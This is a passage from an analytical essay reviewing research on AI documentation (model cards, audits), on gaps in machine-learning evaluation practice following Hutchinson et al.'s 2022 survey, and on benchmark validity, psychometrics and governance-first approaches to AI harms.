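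Cards have since become more common. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of models on Hugging Face had one, with a median length of about 238 words. That length leaves little room for nine sections.

More recent studies find the same gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to turn public information about 97,940 models into standard inventories. It included only models with more than 100 downloads, which excludes most abandoned experiments. The inventories had all the required basic fields but often omitted the models' limitations and information about responsible use, though the tool may have missed some limitations that developers described in ordinary prose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study of 100 cards, found that over 90% covered the model's architecture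 and evaluation metrics, about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand how the model works.

There is less evidence on whether cards help. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared them with 92 similar models over the three weeks before and after. Downloads rose moderately. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so lack of time is a weak reason for not writing one. But a Hugging Face employee wrote these cards, and someone other than the developers cannot record why the developers made their choices.

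More downloads do not mean better decisions either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports only a weak positive correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed. None of these studies examined whether anyone used a card to question a developer, or whether the developer faced consequences as a result. They also cover only models, so they do not test the five dataset documents.

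### Records that nobody acts on

Developers write the half-empty cards voluntarily, and a legal duty like the one on device makers would probably fill some of the gaps, but even a complete record can have no effect. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from disasters. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) Andrew Smart also co-wrote the dataset and audit papers, so the criticism comes partly from one of Hutchinson's own co-authors.

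Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The risk department had reported the problem, but the people in charge did not want to hear it. Engineers likewise warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, and managers overruled them.

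Kroll and colleagues conclude that documentation is necessary for safety but can become a ritual, and that a large amount of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* similarly warns that a cumbersome document may end up only protecting the builder from liability. But the disasters also show the value of records. At Chernobyl, people had made seemingly minor changes to parts of the reactor's control rods without recording them adequately.

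One remedy is to decide in advance what will happen if a result is bad. Kroll and colleagues give the example of site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Managers agree on an "error budget", a limit on how much failure they will accept, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. They can override the rule, but overriding it is deliberately difficult. The clinic could similarly agree, before recording any speech, not to use the software on patients over 70 if it has less than 50 hours of their speech, unless the medical director approves in writing. This still relies on managers keeping their word, and Kroll and colleagues think regulation may have to put pressure on companies where safety conflicts with their interests.

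The same problem affects internal auditors. Raji and colleagues admit that auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They reply that internal audits are only one part of a larger system of checks, and that the audit files can help outside auditors later. That is a reasonable answer if outsiders can get the files, but when an audit is voluntary, the company decides whether they can.

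People affected by a model are in an even weaker position. Mitchell and colleagues hoped these people would use model cards to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better. A rejected job applicant would first have to find out which model had scored the application.

General-purpose models pose a different problem, because a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions has no single intended use to specify. Raji and colleagues recognised in 2020 that AI's many uses would make it hard to govern. A deployer such as the clinic can still write requirements for its own use of a general model and test the model against them. But this leaves the developer with much less to answer for, and the clinic may have no way to inspect the training data.

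Kroll and colleagues warn about shifting responsibility in this way. When an Uber car in automated mode killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. A clinic that writes careful requirements for somebody else's model could similarly be blamed when the model fails, because the only document anyone can find may be the one the clinic signed.

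## Survey evidence on how models are evaluated

A clinic that wants to use somebody else's model would probably start with researchers' published test results. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson and colleagues examined how useful such results are to prospective users. They sampled 200 papers from three leading conferences: 100 on language from ACL (2017 to 2021), 75 on computer vision from CVPR (2019 to 2021) and 25 on medical imaging from MICCAI (2021). The sample predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence of past practice.

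### What the papers reported

Five of the 200 papers contained no evaluation of a model. The table covers the other 195.

| | Language (97 papers) | Vision and medical imaging (98 papers) | All (195 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.I.D. test data | 78 | 97 | 175 (90%) |
| Other test data | 28 | 25 | 53 (27%) |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 7 | 31 (16%) |
| Error bars or similar | 10 | 16 | 26 (13%) |
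| Fairness analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some papers used both kinds of test data, so the first two rows add up to more than 195. Nine papers in ten tested a model on additional data of the same kind as its training data, and few let readers tell whether a small lead over another model was due to chance. Many researchers called their results "significantly better" without testing for statistical significance.

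The most common metrics also hide the difference between kinds of error. Accuracy appeared in 76 papers, and the F-score or an equivalent in 74. The usual F-score, F₁, combines precision and the true positive rate as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). An employer who makes 30 good hires and 20 bad ones, and turns away 10 capable applicants, gets an F₁ of 60 / 90, or 0.67. So does an employer who makes 30 good hires and 10 bad ones but turns away 20 capable applicants. (The paper's own glossary of metrics has two slips. Specificity should be TN / (TN + FP), and F₀.₅ favours precision, not recall.)

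Hutchinson and his co-authors coded the papers themselves, dividing them by expertise, and do not report how often two coders agreed. This omission matters little for coding whether a paper has error bars, but more for judgements about test data. They also studied only published work, and companies may run careful tests that they never publish, so the counts are a poor guide to how companies test products.

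### Six assumptions behind one score

The counts look less damning given what the researchers wanted to know. Hutchinson and colleagues call an evaluation learner-centric if it is meant to judge the learning method. A researcher with a new method wants to know whether it generalises, and accuracy on I.I.D. test data is a sensible way to find out. The problem arises when a developer uses the same test for an application-centric evaluation, which has to predict how the model will work in a particular setting.

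Hutchinson and colleagues identify six assumptions the developer would then be making, and illustrate them with an imaginary app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantries.

| Assumption | What it means | A question it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only the model's effects matter, not how people made it | Did blind people help to design the app? |
| Abstractability from context | Inputs, predictions and right answers capture everything relevant | Can the user ask a person for help when the model is unsure? |
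| Input myopia | Once the model has made a prediction, the input no longer matters | Does the app fail more often on food from less common cuisines? |
| Quantifiability | One number can sum up the effects on everybody | How much is greater independence worth to the user? |
| Equivalent failures | All mistakes are equally bad | Did the app confuse two pasta shapes, or miss an allergen? |
| Test data validity | Results on the test data will hold in use | Do the test photos look like those that blind people take? |

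Each assumption simplifies the evaluation further. Let X be the photo, Y the right answer and Ŷ the model's answer. The first two assumptions reduce the situation in the pantry to Utility(Ŷ, X, Y). Input myopia drops X, which leaves Utility(Ŷ, Y), and quantifiability turns that into an average over all cases. If every right answer is worth 1 and every wrong answer 0, the average is the accuracy, P(Ŷ = Y). The last assumption treats accuracy on the test data as a measure of accuracy in people's kitchens.

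If the app gets 970 of 1,000 test photos right, its accuracy is 97% whether all 30 mistakes are mixed-up pasta shapes or jars of peanut butter labelled as chocolate spread.

The survey supports some of these assumptions better than others. The counts of metrics and test data bear directly on the last two, and the lack of fairness analyses bears on input myopia. Consequentialism is harder to establish, because researchers who say nothing about consent or labellers' pay may think the subject belongs in another document. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that few evaluators make all six assumptions in full. For example, someone who compares error rates between groups avoids input myopia but may still make most of the other assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues ask evaluators to state the assumptions they cannot avoid.

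### What the paper takes from measurement theory

If the makers of the grocery app claim only that it recognises packaging, accuracy on good photos may be a valid measure. The same figure is weak evidence that the app helps people live independently, so using it to support that claim is a problem of construct validity. A problem of consequential validity arises if a charity takes "97% accurate" to mean "safe for people with allergies" and recommends the app to them.

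Hutchinson and colleagues also draw on measurement theory to point out that the "ground truth" is itself a measurement. Somebody had to decide that a comment was toxic or that a face was smiling, and other people might have decided differently. They suggest breaking down results by the labellers' cultural and social backgrounds. But they do not test whether any particular metric is valid, so in 2022 they were borrowing the discipline's questions more than its procedures. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) argues for borrowing more fully, and proposes a four-level framework from the social sciences for measuring these systems' capabilities, behaviour and effects.

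### Software testing as a pattern

The paper's practical advice draws more on software testing. Rostamzadeh, Hutchinson and colleagues had already set out much of it in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021). They think testing a model on a new distribution is an improvement but not enough, because an average over the new data can still hide rare but serious failures. A model with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the other 1%. For a self-driving car, failing to recognise a can in the road is a much smaller mistake than failing to recognise a pedestrian.

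In 1986, Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri proposed testing language software on both a random sample of sentences and sets of sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. Rostamzadeh and colleagues blame the success of statistical methods in the 1990s for the later focus on held-out data.

*Evaluation Gaps* recommends several habits from software engineering, which the grocery app can illustrate. Before training the model, the team writes down that the app must not mistake a food containing peanuts for one without them. It then collects photos of similar jars, some of them blurred or half out of the frame, and sets a pass mark. This follows test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code. The team tests the model alone and again inside the finished app, since errors can compound when components work together. The paper also recommends adversarial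 testing for the most harmful mistakes. Finally, the team shares a record of which tests it ran and which the model failed, perhaps as part of a model card.

One part of the pattern does not transfer easily to machine learning. Programmers can read their tests and often write them, but machine learning developers are, as standard advice, told not to look at the test data. A developer who studies the test photos may make choices that suit only those photos.

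Hutchinson and colleagues reply that incentives differ outside research. Researchers compete for the highest score and may be tempted to cheat, but developers who belong to the community that uses a model would benefit from one that works. They concede that developers from a different society may not care as much whether it works.

I think this reply is incomplete, because overfitting doesn't require cheating. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 photos. Chance will typically move each score by about one percentage point. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score nearly 92% on average, and an honest team that picks it will overestimate its accuracy. Companies also have launch dates and advertising to consider, so their incentives are not always better than those of researchers.

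The conflict comes more from what each test is for. A programmer who fixes a sorting function after a failed test has usually fixed it for other lists too. A test photo is useful mainly because it represents thousands of untested photos, and it no longer represents them well once developers have tuned the model to it. A team can deal with this by keeping two sets of tests. Developers can see the tests for known dangers, such as the peanut jars, and add to them. Someone else keeps a random sample hidden, uses it to estimate overall accuracy, and replaces it from time to time.

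More recent evidence suggests that evaluators have only partly adopted software engineering habits. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses, which are programs that load a model, run it on test items and calculate scores. Only 13 (22.8%) quantified the uncertainty of a score. Only five (8.8%) warned users when a score had dropped since the last run, although programmers routinely check whether a new version has broken something that used to work.

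Zhao and colleagues also classified 16,560 problems and requests that people had posted about these programs. They traced 41.4% to the stage where a harness connects to outside models, datasets and scoring tools, and attributed only 8.3% to scoring errors. The second figure may be too low, because people cannot report faults they have not noticed. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary software test passes or fails, while a fault in a harness may only shift a score slightly.

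### Later reviews of benchmarks

Researchers now compare language models mainly on benchmarks, which combine a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. For example, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that researchers use to measure mathematical reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

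- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues later restate the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, but the share of all benchmarks with a contested definition is about 37%. They also say that 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to get. In their detailed results the share is 39.3%, because 12.3% relied on it entirely and 27.0% combined it with other methods. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

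The figure for statistics is the easiest to compare with the 2022 survey. Between 16% and 29% of the papers in that survey reported significance, error bars or both, depending on how many reported both. The later review's figure of 16.0% is no higher. The comparison is rough because the earlier papers mostly tested models and the later ones introduced benchmarks, but it gives no sign of progress.

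Bean and colleagues judged what benchmark makers wrote. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined the scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using two checks from the social sciences. Model rankings should be similar across benchmarks for the same concept (convergent validity) and agree less across benchmarks for different concepts (discriminant validity). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings.

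Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, because two benchmarks that Desai and colleagues had grouped under the same safety concept ranked models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had trouble with the second, because rankings on "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks often agreed as closely across the two concepts as within each one. The most worrying case is BBQ, a set of questions designed to show whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks, so a model could appear less biased because it reasons better. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

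A low correlation does not show which benchmark is at fault, if either is, because "bias" covers many things and two benchmarks could each measure a different one well. Even so, the correlation is much stronger evidence than the 2022 survey, because it concerns what the scores measure and not just what researchers chose to report. It also supports Hutchinson's claim that measurement theory is useful in practice.

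### Tests made for people

That leaves the question of how much of psychometrics to borrow. Two papers on it have titles that seem to contradict each other.

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, published at a conference in 2025, argue for item response theory and adaptive testing. Two of them work at ETS, the company where Cleary defined test bias in 1966. In item response theory, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

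P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing right. On a question with four options, c might be 0.25. A model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty would then be right 62.5% of the time.

Evaluators can use these estimates to pick the most informative questions for each model. Zhuang and colleagues cite a study that chose 50 questions out of nearly 1,000 and still ranked models in much the same order. The method can also expose bad questions, because the answer key may be wrong if weaker models do better than stronger ones on a question.

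Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue against treating a language model's score on a human test as evidence of a human trait. Test makers calibrate personality tests on people, and the questions may not work the same way for a model. They want evaluators to check for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. This is closely related to checking for differential item functioning (DIF), with people and language models as the two groups.

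A model's score on a personality test can easily mislead. These tests score some questions in reverse, so agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" have opposite effects on the score. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person even though its answers didn't depend on the content of the questions.

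The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Zhuang and colleagues mostly want to apply psychometric methods to questions written for AI, estimating difficulty from models' answers, and they allow that a separate "Machine Psychometrics" may be needed. Sühr and colleagues want to use psychometric methods to build new tests for AI, and they recommend the American testing standards as a blueprint. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) had already taken this middle position.

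They differ more over whether models are similar enough for evaluators to calibrate a test on them. Zhuang and colleagues think that shared designs and training data make models fairly uniform. Sühr and colleagues doubt that evaluators can assume this, since developers train models on different subjects. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law could raise a model's average score without making it more intelligent in general. I think this doubt is justified, but it is a reason to check a psychometric method on the models in question rather than to avoid psychometrics.

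### From evaluation to governance

Better benchmarks would still leave out much of what happens when people use a model. For *Measuring What Matters* (not the benchmark review of the same name), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. Fairness, which no paper in the 2022 sample had analysed, accounted for 46.4% of them. But 87.5% of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output, and few measures of any kind covered how parts of a system interact. Negar Rostamzadeh co-wrote both this review and *Evaluation Gaps*, so the two are not fully independent.

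In later work, Hutchinson questions whether more measures would solve the problem. In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024), Berman, Cooper and two colleagues, including Hutchinson as last author, criticise the lists of social harms that evaluators use to decide what to test. They argue that harms depend on the setting, that some cannot be compared on a common scale, and that whoever writes the list gains power over which harms count.

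Their best example concerns Indigenous languages. Some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, than about access to language technology. If a speech model works badly in one of their languages, the obvious remedy to an evaluator is to collect more recordings, which may conflict with that priority. A developer cannot settle the conflict by measuring the error rate more precisely. Berman and colleagues say that such decisions require community leadership, so they propose a "governance-first approach", in which affected communities have a say in how developers deploy a system and developers answer to them. In *On the limits of evaluation*, a closely related paper that Google Research also lists among Hutchinson's publications, Berman and Cooper (2024) likewise conclude that many of these problems are matters of governance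 more than evaluation.

This extends the diagnosis in *Evaluation Gaps*, where Hutchinson and his co-authors objected to ignoring context and putting every harm on one scale. The proposed remedy changed more than the diagnosis. In 2022 they mostly recommended fuller evaluations, with more metrics, separate results for different groups and comments from affected people. By 2024 Hutchinson and his new co-authors doubted that predicting harms would work as well as monitoring and control by governments or the people affected. This change also shifts attention from the information phase of accountability to discussion and consequences.

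Berman and colleagues don't reject evaluation, and they accept that lists of harms can be useful once suitable governance exists. Such lists can also show which harms nobody is testing for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses one to map existing evaluations, and distinguishes tests that flag a possible harm from studies of how the harm occurs in society. The main weakness of the proposal is that Berman and colleagues' paper leaves out practical recommendations. It is fairly clear whom to consult about a speech recogniser for one community, but much less clear who should speak for all the users of a general chatbot. Even that community would need to know the recogniser's error rates before deciding whether to keep it.
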